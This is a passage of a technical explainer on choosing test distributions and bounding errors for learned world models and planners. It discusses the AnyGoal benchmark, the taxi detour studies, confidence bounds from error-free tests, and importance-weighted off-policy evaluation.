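An equilibrium player is a third option for games. At equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Aguilar Martín notes that an equilibrium opponent might exploit a missing rule more severely or might never let the rule come up. The choice made little difference in Leduc poker, a two-player game with six cards. Aguilar Martín computed an approximate equilibrium for it and found that, on average, only 0.013% of the equilibrium players' decisions would fall in situations that 8,000 random games had missed. None of the 1,259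 sampled decisions by the ordinary planner did.

Equilibrium play is a sensible standard for a program that will face strong opponents who look for weaknesses. It is less suitable for a program meant for beginners, who make mistakes that an equilibrium player never would. The positions that follow those mistakes may never occur in equilibrium play.

Evaluators should record the search settings, whichever player they choose. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* calls a failure a search error if another planner with the same model, cost function and computing budget would have avoided it. Changing how the planner samples actions, without changing the models, raised success in all nine of the paper's combinations of model and benchmark. An evaluator who defines the deployment distribution by naming the model but not the planner would treat the systems before and after that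 change as the same.

### Why expert recordings mislead too

Recordings of skilled behaviour include the states that matter, which random play may miss, but they contain few of the actions a planner will consider in those states. A test on these recordings can therefore be meaningless.

*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that a model can have zero error on recordings of an expert and still be useless to a planner. Let T(s,a) be the true next state, and suppose the expert always takes the action π(s) in state s. A model that ignores the action it receives and always returns T(s,π(s)) has zero error on the recordings, because every recorded transition has a = π(s). But in any given state it predicts the same result for every candidate action, so a planner cannot use it to choose between them.

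Real experts vary their actions, so real models are less extreme. Nam and colleagues looked for a milder version by holding a state fixed, replacing the recorded action with others, and measuring how much the model's internal prediction changed. The prediction changed less where the task had most constrained the expert's behaviour. In Push-T, for example, where an agent has to push a T-shaped block onto a target, the recorded agent nearly always moves towards the block when far from it. A model that had partly learned the expert's habits instead of the effects of actions would be expected to show this low sensitivity, but low sensitivity doesn't prove that the predictions are wrong.

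### AnyGoal: familiar parts in new combinations

AnyGoal, released in October 2026, tests what happens when the goal changes and the physics stays the same. It adds eight variants to four common tasks, with 400 recorded episodes of each. In one variant, Avoid-T, the agent from Push-T has to move to a corner without touching the block. Nam and colleagues train each model only on the original task, then evaluate it on that task and its variants.

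A model could fail such a test simply because the new task contains positions or actions it has never seen. To rule this out, the benchmark checks each factor separately, such as the agent's position, the block's angle or the action. There are three checks:

- At least 99% of the new values must lie between the smallest and largest values in the training data. (This check doesn't apply to angles that wrap around.)
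- At least 95% must be no further from the training average than the 99th percentile of the training data, using the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how widely the data spread in each direction.
- At least 95% must fall where a smoothed histogram of the training data is at least as dense as it is at the training data's own 1st percentile.

Every factor in every variant passed the density test individually. A further check applies the test to the action, the agent and the objects together. A low score is the desired result here, because it means that familiar parts appear in a rare combination. An evaluator could run both checks on a planned deployment, since checking only that each variable is "within the training range" leaves rare combinations untested.

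The table gives results for Push-T and two variants. In Stack-T, the agent must push the block into a new position overlapping the target. The planner was the cross-entropy method, with the same settings throughout. The model in the last row receives the true positions instead of images. The error columns give each model's one-step prediction error as a multiple of its error on Push-T.

| Model | Push-T success | Avoid-T success | Avoid-T error | Stack-T success | Stack-T error |
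|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 84.7% | 27.3% | 1.42× | 46.0% | 8.01× |
| Sensorimotor World Model | 84.7% | 85.3% | 1.59× | 32.0% | 2.12× |
| DINO-WM | 74.0% | 11.3% | 1.14× | 40.7% | 2.38× |
| DriftWorld | 43.3% | 0.0% | 0.71× | 19.3% | 2.54× |
| IRASim | 5.3% | 0.0% | 0.77× | 4.0% | 1.36× |
| Predictor given true positions | 92.7% | 100.0% | 1.19× | 70.7% | 476× |

All three models that received true positions succeeded in at least 99% of attempts on Avoid-T, more often than on Push-T. LeWorldModel and DINO-WM collapsed on this easy task, which suggests that much of their trouble lies in turning unfamiliar images into useful vectors. The Sensorimotor World Model kept its success rate. It has nearly the same architecture as LeWorldModel but also learns to infer which action led from one state to the next, so its vectors have to retain the effects of actions. Even with this training,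 its success fell to 32% on Stack-T.

The prediction errors on Avoid-T did not indicate which models would lose success. DriftWorld's error fell by 29% while its success fell from 43.3% to zero, and the Sensorimotor World Model had the largest increase in error but no loss of success. One likely reason is that Nam and colleagues measured prediction error on recorded Avoid-T episodes, while the planner queried the models about thousands of other action sequences. Changing the goal of the recorded episodes does not add the states the planner queries to the test.

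Tasks that involve contact were hard even for models given the true positions. On Extract-Peg, where a robot arm has to pull a peg out of a slot after training on inserting it, their success rates fell from 71–74% to 17–25%. Some of the error multiples in these tasks overstate the problem. The error on Stack-T was 476 times the error on Push-T, but the Push-T error was only about 0.000005, and the planner still succeeded on Stack-T 70.7% of the time.

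Whether these failures matter depends on the use. If a robot will only push blocks to the target it trained on, 84.7% is the relevant figure for LeWorldModel, and Avoid-T doesn't belong in the deployment distribution. If users can choose new goals, a test on the original goal can overstate how well the robot will work. But some new goals are easier. For example, DINO-WM's success rose from 60.0% to 88.7% when the task changed from moving a cube to moving the arm without it.

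### Detours, starting points and the taxi study

An earlier study, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), showed how much disturbances can matter. The researchers trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each network predicted the next turn from the starting point, the destination and the turns so far. The networks chose routes directly, without a separate planner, but testing them also requires deciding which states to include.

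Vafa and colleagues trained one network on shortest routes, a second on shortest routes under randomly altered street lengths, and a third on random walks. On the usual test, nearly 100% of the turns predicted by all three networks were legal. Vafa and colleagues then added detours. At each step, with a set probability, they replaced the network's turn with a random legal one and let the network continue from there. The table shows the share of rides that remained valid to the end.

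| Training data | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest routes, altered lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The right-hand column is a stress test, because no ordinary driver ignores three directions out of four. The 1% column is closer to ordinary use, since drivers do occasionally miss a turn. At that rate, the network trained on shortest routes failed on almost a third of rides. Its training data contained no examples of what to do after a wrong turn.

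Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. They tested two existing networks, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. Without interference, both always produced legal games. When random legal moves replaced 10% of their choices, the championship network finished 5% of games legally and the synthetic network finished 97%.

The taxi comparison has a weakness, because the random-walk network also had the most data: 91 million rides, against 31 million for altered lengths and 2.9 million for shortest routes. Quantity alone probably doesn't explain the result, since the network trained on altered lengths was much larger than the shortest-route network and had ten times as many rides, but handled detours no better. Random data worked well here, though random games were a poor test of army5x5a, because the coverage differed. Tens of millions of random walks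 can visit all 4,580 Manhattan intersections in this data set in many different ways, while 40 random games include very little of the end of a long game.

Later work suggests that Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that even the random-walk network had an incoherent map of the city was too strong. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) found in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that one pass through the random-walk data was not enough for training to converge. After six passes, an ordinary network completed 85% of rides that had detours at 75% of turns. A network that also learned to predict its own next internal state completed 95%, although the map reconstructed from its routes still had some false streets.

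In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside a random-walk network. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the network's activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. The network's failures came from losing track of its position on the map. This happened mostly on long rides that were still far from their destination, which they define as at least 60 moves made and at least 20 to go. Such states made up 0.1% of states in ordinary rides and 5.4% of states in the stress test used to reconstruct the maps. The mismatch ratio is about 54, but it could be anywhere from about 36 to 108 because the 0.1% is rounded.

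Part of that mismatch came from the choice of starting points. Training rides typically began nine moves from their destination, while the stress test used pairs with a median distance of 32 moves. Detours have a similar effect because a forced wrong turn usually leads away from the destination. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the network's signal for its current position, success with detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. Whether the network's map is wrong or the network loses track of its position doesn't change the decision about using it on long rides. The explanation does matter for repair, since it suggests adding long rides with distant destinations to the training data.

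Any reported result has to include the rate of disturbance. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) also reports better robustness to detours in Manhattan, but with detours at only 1% of turns. The original random-walk network already completed 99% of rides at that rate, so the result can't be compared with the 85% and 95% that Teoh and colleagues obtained with detours at 75% of turns.

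### A written specification

The following specification is for an imaginary phone app that plays army5x5a with the material rule, using a program written by a language model. The percentages are invented. A real team would take them from records of use or, before release, from a trial with a small group of players.

| Choice | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Single games against people, on a phone. Tournaments and move-by-move teaching are outside the scope. |
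| Planner | Monte Carlo tree search, 600 simulations per move, exploration constant 1.41, random playouts. |
| Opponents | 80% human players from the trial, 20% the same planner running on the true rules. |
| Starting states | 90% the standard opening, 10% unfinished games that players resume. |
| Goal | Win. A draw counts as half a win. |
| Disturbances | On 5% of moves, the phone is busy and the search stops after 100 simulations. |
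| Source of states | Games by the candidate's planner and games by a reference planner on the true rules, reported separately. |
| States counted | All played states, and a random sample of 1,000 queried states per game. |
| Unit | Each game has equal weight. For each region below, report the share of games with at least one query in it, using the full query log. |
| Regions reported separately | Positions at the 100-move limit with unequal pieces, positions within ten moves of the limit, and captures of a general. |
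| Valid until | Any change to the program, the search settings or the mix of opponents. |

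## Sampling with a trusted planner and bounding the remaining error

When the true rules or a trusted simulator exist, a tester can run a reference planner on them to reach the positions that matter, instead of relying on random games. The tester records the planner's games and compares the candidate model's answers with the true ones in every position. Aguilar Martín recommends mixing these games with random ones and sampling both after the candidate is finished.

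A few reference games can improve a small test a lot. Suppose the material rule in army5x5a decides 20% of reference games, compared with 2.5% of random games. A test of 40 random games would miss the rule 36% of the time. Replacing ten of them with reference games lowers that probability to 0.9747³⁰ × 0.8¹⁰, or about 5%.

But those ten games take around 300,000 random playouts, at about 50 moves per game and 600 simulations per move. In the same computing time, a tester could play thousands of complete random games and would almost certainly see the material rule. Reference games are worth the computation when random play would need an impractical number of games, which can happen quickly as games get longer.

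The random share is still useful because a reference planner avoids entire kinds of positions. It rarely leaves its general undefended, for example, so its games provide little evidence about the positions a beginner reaches. Lehrach and colleagues used a similar mix in the broader check of their finished programs, so some games paired a strong player with one that blundered.

### Why the candidate should not supply all the test states

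A test that uses only the candidate's own planner can miss mistakes, even though the developer will deploy that planner. If the candidate wrongly rules out a good move, the planner may never try that move and reveal the mistake, as with the earlier model of a building with an imaginary wall.

Research on automated planning has a neat way to check for errors in both directions. In this field, a planning domain is a formal list of actions, each with the conditions it requires and the effects it has. Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, had language models write planning domains from descriptions in English. They then tried plans from the true domain in the generated one, and plans from the generated domain in the true one. The score for a problem is

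½ × (share of true plans that work in the generated domain + share of generated plans that work in the true domain).

Suppose a generated domain for a delivery robot omits the rule that the robot's gripper must be empty before it picks up a box. Every true plan still works in this domain, so the first share is 100%. But the domain's own plans may have the robot carry two boxes at once, and those plans fail under the true rules. Now suppose the domain instead requires the robot to recharge before every trip. Its own plans work under the true rules, though slowly, but true plans that skip recharging fail in the generated domain. Catching both mistakes therefore requires testing plans from both domains.

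The two shares are more useful separately than averaged, because an average of 0.5 could come from either mistake. A perfect score doesn't prove that the domain is correct. *Large Language Models as Planning Domain Generators* (2024), which introduced an earlier version of the measure, describes agreement on a sample of plans as necessary for two domains to be equivalent, so a single disagreement shows that they differ.

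Runs with the candidate are therefore useful alongside reference games but are a poor replacement for them. For latent world models, Tian and colleagues propose repeating their check of the plan after every search round on about 50 problems that are not in the final evaluation. Where they found serious trouble, the final plan failed on at least 14% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. At that failure rate, a test on 50 such problems would show no failures only about once in 2,000 times.

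### From a perfect test to a limit on errors

To bound how often a candidate that passes every test game could still be wrong, let h be the probability that a test game includes at least one situation the candidate gets wrong. If the comparison catches every error that a game reaches, the candidate passes one game with probability 1 − h and N independent games with probability (1 − h)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−hN).

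Now choose a small risk δ, such as 5%. If h were greater than ln(1/δ)/N, the candidate would pass with a probability below δ. A tester who sees it pass can therefore state, with confidence 1 − δ, that

h ≤ ln(1/δ)/N.

For δ = 5%, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so 300 games without an error give a limit of 1%. The 95% means that a candidate with h above the limit would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a candidate that passes has a 95% chance of being good, because that chance also depends on how many bad candidates the developer tends to produce.

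Safety engineers have used this limit for decades. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) applies it to systems that shut down nuclear reactors in an emergency. Engineers tested the software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, with 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that it would fail in at most one in 1,000 emergencies. At 99% confidence, 5,000 tests without a failure give a limit of 0.00092, just under the target of 0.001.

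The limit covers only errors that the comparison can catch. In games with hidden information, for example, a test of next states never runs the inference function, which lists the hidden situations that fit what a player has seen. Aguilar Martín showed this with a version of tic-tac-toe in which neither player can see the centre square. A language model given instructions that left out this rule wrote a program with perfect transition accuracy, but the program gave players the correct view of the board in only 2% of cases and the correct list of possible states in 18%. Testing more games would not have revealed these errors unless the tester also checked the views and the lists.

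### Why the candidate must be fixed first

In the proof, h is a fixed number while the tester draws the games. Passing those games is much weaker evidence if the developer has already used them to correct the program, because the developer kept revising until the program passed.

A similar bound still holds when the training games are also the test, but it is much looser. Fewer than 2^(ℓ+1) programs can be written in ℓ bits or less. Requiring the guarantee to hold for all of them at once gives

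h ≤ ((ℓ + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/N.

For a program of 10,000 bits (about 1.25 kilobytes) and 8,000 games, the limit on the remaining error is 0.87. If the program is fixed before the games are drawn, the limit is 0.00037. Aguilar Martín therefore recommends drawing new games after the program is written, which takes little effort when the tester has the true rules.

In the follow-up on control tasks, Aguilar Martín retested 650 programs that had scored perfectly on the runs used to write them. Forty of them made errors on a fresh sample of 40 random runs. For 39 of these programs, every error involved a wall or another special region of the task. The other had an invented rule. So about one in 16 perfect scores was due to what the first sample happened to contain. The proportion might differ elsewhere, since many of the programs shared samples and all came from tasks built to contain rare events.

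If a developer plans in advance for up to k attempts, each with new games, replacing δ with δ/k keeps the total risk of accepting a bad version below δ. This requires a modest number of extra games. In the earlier experiment with seven batches of 120 games, the chance that at least one batch missed the material rule was 28%. Batches of 193 games would have kept it below 5%.

### Carrying the limit over to another player

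An error limit estimated from random games may not hold for another player, who may often reach situations that random play rarely reaches. As the previous section showed, with at most b options per move and at most d moves, another player can reach a situation up to bᵈ times as often as random play does.

To see why, take any sequence of d moves. A random player makes each move with probability at least 1/b, so it plays the whole sequence with probability at least 1/bᵈ. A skilled player might play it every time. The cards or other chance events are equally likely for both, so they don't change the ratio. Adding up all the sequences that lead to an error gives

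h for any other player ≤ bᵈ × ln(1/δ)/N.

This is useful for very short games only, because every extra move multiplies the limit by b.

Reference games avoid the factor for the player that generates them. Suppose a share q of the test games comes from the reference player and the rest are random. The overall probability of hitting an error is then

h = (1 − q) × h_random + q × h_reference.

Both terms are at least zero, so h_reference is at most h/q. Combining this with the limit on h gives

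h_reference ≤ ln(1/δ)/(qN).

Since qN is the number of reference games, this is the original limit with only those games counted. The random games give a separate limit for random play, and the bᵈ factor still applies to every player not in the test.

Leduc poker shows how much this matters. It has two rounds of betting, with at most three options per decision and at most eight decisions in a game. With 8,000 random games and δ = 5%, an inference function that passes would make errors in at most 0.037% of random games. Multiplying by 3⁸ = 6,561 gives a limit of about 2.5 for an arbitrary player, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. If half the games come from a reference player instead, its limit is 3.0/4,000, or 0.075%. To guarantee the same limit for that player from random games alone, the tester would need about 26 million of them. (These are calculations from the formula.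 Aguilar Martín did not run the mixed test on Leduc poker.)

### When a test can cover everything

In a small enough game, a tester can show that random play has almost certainly reached every relevant situation. In a card game, these situations are information sets, groups of positions that look the same to the player about to act. The miss formula gives the chance that the test misses a particular information set. Adding these chances for every information set gives an upper limit on the chance that the test misses at least one.

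Kuhn poker has three cards and a single round of betting, so it has only 12 information sets. Random play reaches even the rarest of them in one game out of 12. Aguilar Martín calculated that 80 random games have at most a 0.28% chance of missing one or more of them. A program that passes a test on those games is therefore almost certainly correct at every information set, whatever strategies the players use.

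Leduc poker has 576 information sets, and the rarest comes up in 3.5 of every 10,000 random games on average. Reaching each of them at least once with 95% confidence takes about 27,000 random games, more than three times the 8,000 in the test. The table compares the two kinds of guarantee and gives the limits on errors at 95% confidence.

| Test | Chance of missing an information set | Random games that hit an error | Other players' games that hit an error |
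|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, 80 random games | at most 0.28% | at most 3.7% | at most 30%, for any player |
| Leduc, 8,000 random games | no useful limit | at most 0.037% | no useful limit |
| Leduc, 4,000 random and 4,000 reference games | not calculated | at most 0.075% | at most 0.075%, for the reference player |

For Kuhn poker, full coverage is the better guarantee because it rules out errors anywhere, while the general limit still allows an error in 30% of some player's games. Full coverage also holds when the developer used the same games to write the program, because the program has still been tested in every situation. The general limit needs no list of information sets, so it also works for games with too many to list.

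A tester can also try to cover only the situations that good players reach. Aguilar Martín ran 200 Leduc games between planners and found 146 information sets in them. The chance that 8,000 random games miss at least one of them is at most 2.7%. For the 316 information sets that an approximate equilibrium player reaches in at least one game out of 1,000, the bound is 2.1%. These results are reassuring for Leduc, although 200 games may not include everything the planner would do.

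Making the game deeper had little effect on coverage. When Aguilar Martín increased the number of raises allowed per round from two to four, random play still covered every sampled decision by the planner. With six raises, it missed five of 396. Long betting sequences need both players to keep raising, and a good player with a weak hand folds or calls instead, so in poker the deep positions are reached by random players. Depth alone therefore doesn't make random testing unsafe, but it is a danger in games where only good players survive long enough to reach the deep positions.

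### Beacon: a perfect score and 1,200 losses

Aguilar Martín invented such a game, called Beacon. Each of the two players has a hidden type, 0 or 1, and knows only their own. The players take turns for eight rounds. A player of type t who has already made k safe moves must choose 0 if k + t is even and 1 if it is odd. The other choice loses immediately.

If both players survive, each guesses the other's type. A player wins by guessing correctly when the opponent guesses wrong, and otherwise the game is a draw. The guess is easy for a player who has watched the opponent's moves, because a single safe move reveals the type of the player who made it. For example, a player whose first move is 1 must be type 1.

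A random player has a one in two chance of surviving each move. Each player has to survive eight moves, so a random game reaches the final guess with probability 1/2¹⁶, or once in 65,536 games. Two players who know the rules reach it every time. Since a real game can come this close to the general limit, the exponential factor in that limit isn't just the result of a loose proof.

Aguilar Martín wrote the candidate program by hand. Its inference function was correct throughout the survival rounds but reversed the opponent's type at the final guess. The test played 2,000 random games and checked the function's answer for both players in every position. Most games ended within a few moves, so there were only 8,156 checks, and the program passed them all. This was expected because a sample of 2,000 random games has a 97% chance of never reaching the final guess.

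The planner then used the program in 1,200 games against an opponent with the correct function, and lost every one. When both players had the correct function, all 1,200 games were draws. The planner therefore scores half a point less per game with the program than with the correct function. Aguilar Martín confirmed that this difference is exact by working through all eight combinations of types and seats.

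Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a reference game, in which the planner used the true rules, was enough to reject the program. The new test made 8,190 checks and found four errors, one for each player in each of the two final positions. A tester using only random games would need about 196,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding the error. With ten rounds instead of eight, the tester would need 16 times as many random games, but a reference game would be only four moves longer.

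One reference game is not generally enough. It was enough in this test because the reference planner always reaches the final guess. The general limit for a single reference game is ln(20)/1, or about 3, which rules out nothing, and the exact version, (1 − h)¹ ≥ 0.05, only limits h to 95%. If the faulty region came up in a tenth of reference games, one game would miss it 90% of the time, and a tester would need 29 games for a 95% chance of finding it. A tester who doesn't know where the fault is still needs about 300 games to limit such errors to 1% of reference games.

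Beacon is an artificial game with little strategy, and Aguilar Martín presents it only to show that this kind of failure can happen. A natural game might combine the same need to survive with decisions that even good players get wrong, so the reference planner would reach the deep positions only some of the time.

### Searching the true game for counterexamples

A tester who has the true rules can also search for a disagreement without choosing a player. The tester starts at the opening position, compares the candidate's answers with the true ones, and continues to the positions that follow.

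In Beacon, Aguilar Martín always expanded the deepest unfinished position first. The search found the error after 17 positions and 34 checks, one for each player in each position. It was this short because every wrong move in Beacon ends the game, which leaves only one continuation at each step. The 17 positions are the opening and the positions after each of the 16 safe moves.

In most games, several moves keep the game going. With three such moves at every turn, there are 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, sequences of 16 moves. A depth-first search would still reach the end of one sequence quickly, but it could have to check millions of positions to find a fault that affects only a few sequences. If the search runs out of time without finding a disagreement, it has shown only that the candidate is right in the positions it checked. Checking every reachable position, as Aguilar Martín did for tic-tac-toe,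 is conclusive but soon becomes impractical.

For continuous tasks, a tester can compare the two models on a dense grid of states and actions. Aguilar Martín found this useful for four programs that modelled the pendulum's real stop correctly but added a second stop that didn't exist. A fresh random test accepted three of them, and those three also scored perfectly on another 100 random runs. The grid found between 131 and 280 wrong points in each of the four programs. Three of the invented stops were at the edge of the region that gives the smaller reward. A planner with the true dynamics collects that reward, so a few reference runs would probably have found those three stops too. Grids become impractical as variables are added. With 100 values per variable, three variables make a million points and five make ten billion.

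A formal proof can replace sampling and search when the rules are in a suitable language. *D-VAL* (Shrinah, Long and Eder, 2021) presents a tool that checks whether two planning domains can solve the same problems for any set of objects. The tool confirmed the equivalence of every pair examined in less than 43 seconds. The paper also proves that the method is sound and complete, so it gives neither false confirmations nor false alarms. However, both models must be written in the restricted language of planning domains. No general method can decide whether two arbitrary Python programs behave the same way, so most code world models will still need tests.

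### When the reference planner differs from the deployed one

The best reference is usually the planner the developer will deploy, run with the same settings on the true rules. Its games can still differ from those it plays once deployed, because it will then search the candidate model instead. In the example of the cart and the missing wall, a tester who compared only the states reached in play could miss the fault, however many reference games they ran.

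Comparing queried states solves this problem, because the chance of a bad query limits the loss in play and is the same whichever of the two models the planner searches. A tester can therefore play n reference games, send every query to the candidate as well, and compare the answers. Because the search runs on the true rules, every query has a correct answer. If the two models agree on every query in all n games, applying the earlier limit to queries gives

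loss in play ≤ ln(1/δ)/n.

After 300 such games, the tester can be 95% confident that the candidate lowers the planner's score by at most 0.01 points per game against the same opponents. This is a much stronger claim than one about accuracy, and the tester can make it without playing any games with the candidate. Rejecting a bad program this way also takes far fewer games than rejecting it by measuring scores. If the search queries a missing rule in a quarter of games, 11 games have a 95% chance of exposing it.

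The drawback of this test is that a single harmless disagreement fails the candidate, and a tree search may query a huge number of positions in a game. When a candidate fails this way, the tester can correct the error or measure the loss in actual games. The conditions of the earlier proof still apply.

Sometimes the deployed planner can't be the reference, for example because the trusted simulator is too slow for a full search. The guarantee then weakens by a factor of M, the mismatch ratio. If the deployed planner reaches no region more than M times as often as the reference does, its limit is M × ln(1/δ)/(qN). For example, if the deployed planner reaches the end of the game in 60% of games and the reference does so in 30%, M is at least 2, and the tester needs at least twice as many reference games to get the same limit.

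Bishop and Povyakalo use the same ratio when the mix of emergencies at a reactor differs from the mix in the test. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests from five classes of emergency, which gives a 95% limit of 0.001 on its failure rate. The rarest class is expected to make up 0.2% of emergencies, so it gets six tests. If it actually makes up 10.2%, M is 51 and the limit rises to 0.051. A more exact calculation gives 0.040, which is still 40 times the original limit.

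A relatively small number of extra tests can prevent most of this increase. Adding 300 tests of the rarest class keeps the limit within about 2.3 times its original value, even if a different class is ten percentage points more common than expected. Adding 300 tests to every class, or 1,500 in all, keeps the original limit. Setting a minimum number of tests for each class requires the fewest extra tests. Bishop and Povyakalo suggest a minimum of five, which for 50 very rare classes would add at most 250 tests to a set of 4,600.

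A game tester could treat the regions in the written specification as classes and start extra reference games inside the rare ones. This protects against a change in how often each region comes up, but not against a change in which positions occur within it. If the reference planner always enters the endgame with equal pieces and the deployed planner enters it a piece behind, extra endgames from the reference will not include the positions the deployed planner faces. Using two or three different reference planners, some playing against weak opponents, would make such gaps less likely. Each planner then gets its own error limit, based on the number of games it contributed.

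## Estimating deployment error from logged data and rare-event sampling

A reference planner needs the true rules or a trusted simulator. A team replacing the controller of a warehouse robot may have neither, only months of recordings from the old controller. The team can't let the new planner run freely until its world model has passed a test. The recordings probably include many of the situations the new planner will face, but in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting corrects the proportions by counting some recorded cases more than others.

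### Weighting the logged cases

Let D_log(x) and D_dep(x) be the shares of situation x in the logs and in deployment, with e(x) again the model's error. Multiplying and dividing each term of the deployment error by D_log(x) turns it into an average over the logs:

Σₓ D_dep(x)·e(x) = Σₓ D_log(x)·w(x)·e(x), where w(x) = D_dep(x) / D_log(x).

The ratio w(x) is the importance weight. To estimate the deployment error from n logged cases, the team multiplies each case's error by its weight, adds up the results and divides by n. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead introduces a small bias but usually makes the estimate steadier.

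The identity assumes covariate shift, which *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) defines as a change in how often each input occurs while the distribution of outcomes for any given input stays the same. If the warehouse lays a slippery new floor, the same push moves a box further than before, and reweighting the old recordings cannot correct for this.

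Suppose the team has 1,000 logged transitions, of which 10 (1%) come from crowded shelves, and the new planner will spend 30% of its time there. Each of those 10 cases gets a weight of 0.30/0.01 = 30, and each of the others gets 0.70/0.99, or about 0.71. If the model is wrong in 4 of the 10 crowded-shelf cases and 5 of the other 990, its raw error is 0.9%, but the weighted estimate is (4 × 30 + 5 × 0.71)/1,000, or about 12.4%.

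The weighted figure is also much noisier, because so few cases carry so much weight. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 1,000² / (10 × 30² + 990 × 0.71²) ≈ 105.

The 1,000 logged cases are therefore about as informative as 105 cases collected in deployment. Even 105 is optimistic, because nearly all the errors occur at crowded shelves, where only ten of the logged cases were collected. One fewer error among those ten would lower the estimated error rate by three percentage points.

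Even if the model passed all ten crowded-shelf cases, its error rate on crowded shelves could still be high. The weighted estimate for those shelves would be zero, but a model that fails on 26% of them has a 5% chance of passing ten cases. Those failures alone would produce a deployment error of nearly 8%. A team should therefore report how many cases carry the largest weights, as well as the effective sample size.

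### Where the weights come from

The shelf example weights each group by its mismatch ratio, which requires knowing the group's share in deployment. It also assumes that cases within a group are alike in the logs and in deployment. If the ten logged shelf cases all involved boxes and the new planner will mostly handle bags, a weight of 30 makes the boxes count for more but adds no information about bags.

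When there are no natural groups, a classifier can supply the weights. The team needs a sample of deployment inputs but not the outcomes that followed them. For a world model, it can get queried states and actions by running the new planner's search from recorded starting points, without moving the robot. It then trains the classifier to tell logged inputs from deployment inputs. If π(x) is the classifier's probability that x came from deployment, and n_log and n_dep are the two sample sizes, Bayes' rule gives

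w(x) = (n_log / n_dep) · π(x) / (1 − π(x)).

*Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) adds cross-fitting, which splits the data into parts and weights each part with a classifier trained on the others, so the classifier can't have memorised the cases it weights.

Large weights are very sensitive to the classifier's probabilities. With samples of equal size, a crowded-shelf case should get a probability of 0.968, which gives the correct weight of 30. If the classifier outputs 0.98 instead, the weight is 49. *Locally Optimized Random Forests* (2019) reports that this sensitivity causes severe instability even with a single input variable. *KMM-CP* (2026) avoids the probabilities by using kernel mean matching, which chooses weights so that the weighted logs match the deployment sample on a large family of averages.

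Another remedy is to cap the weights. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) proves that classifier-based weights work after suitable truncation, but a low cap can make the estimate miss error that the weights were meant to reveal. In the shelf example, a cap of 10 would reduce the estimated error from 12.4% to 4.4%.

Changing the model changes the deployment distribution, a difficulty that *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning* (2022) also raises. A team that repairs its model therefore has to collect new deployment inputs and recompute the weights.

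Sometimes the weights follow directly from action probabilities. Suppose the old controller sometimes acted at random and recorded the probability of each action. The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever controller chose it, so the environment's probabilities cancel, and the weight of a whole episode is

w = ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ|sₜ) / π_old(aₜ|sₜ).

This weight is exact and needs no classifier. If the old probabilities are missing, the team can estimate them from how often the controller took each action in similar states.

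### Why long episodes defeat the weights

The weight of an episode is a product with one factor per step, so its variance can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Suppose the old controller chose between two actions with equal probability, and the new one takes the better action 90% of the time. Each step multiplies the weight by either 1.8 or 0.2, and the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.64 per step. The effective sample size of 10,000 logged episodes is then about 71 if they last ten steps and less than one if they last 20.

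The problem is even worse for a planner that always picks the same action in a given state, because an episode gets a weight of zero as soon as the recorded action differs from the planner's, as *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains. If episodes have eight moves with three options each, and the recorded actions were chosen uniformly at random, only about one episode in 6,561 would get a nonzero weight.

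Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's average score from data that another policy produced. One method weights each episode by the product of its action ratios, where a ratio is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. A simple improvement is to weight the reward at each step using only the ratios up to that step, since later actions can't affect it. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) goes further by weighting individual states and actions instead of whole episodes. Its example is a ring of states where the old policy usually moves clockwise and the new one usually moves anticlockwise. The variance of the episode weights grows exponentially with episode length, but both policies visit every state equally often, so only the current action's ratio is needed.

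This approach suits world models because replacing the reward with the model's error e(s,a) gives the average error per transition in deployment, which is what an acceptance test of transition accuracy should measure. However, nobody knows how often the new policy will visit each state. Liu, Tang and colleagues learn the ratio from a balance condition, which requires the weighted traffic arriving at a state to equal the weighted traffic leaving it in the long run. A badly learned ratio can give a stable but wrong estimate.

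### Combining a model with the data

Doubly robust estimators use a model to predict the new policy's score and use the logs to correct the prediction. For a single decision, Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, give the estimate as

V̂(s) + ρ·(r − Q̂(s,a)).

V̂(s) is the model's prediction of the new policy's average reward in state s, and Q̂(s,a) is its prediction of the reward for the recorded action a. The recorded reward is r, and ρ is the new policy's probability of taking that action divided by the old policy's. Jiang and Li extend this to longer episodes by working backwards from the last step and applying the same correction at each step.

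If the model predicts well, the term in brackets is small, so a large ρ does less damage. The formula reduces to ordinary weighting when the model predicts zero everywhere. The estimate is unbiased in both cases as long as the action probabilities are known. If they have to be estimated, the estimate still converges to the true value as the sample grows when either the probabilities or the model is right, hence the name. The average correction also estimates the model's error in evaluating the new policy.

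The model and the policy must not depend on the data used for the correction. Even a perfect model doesn't remove the variance that comes from a random environment, and the weights still multiply that variance.

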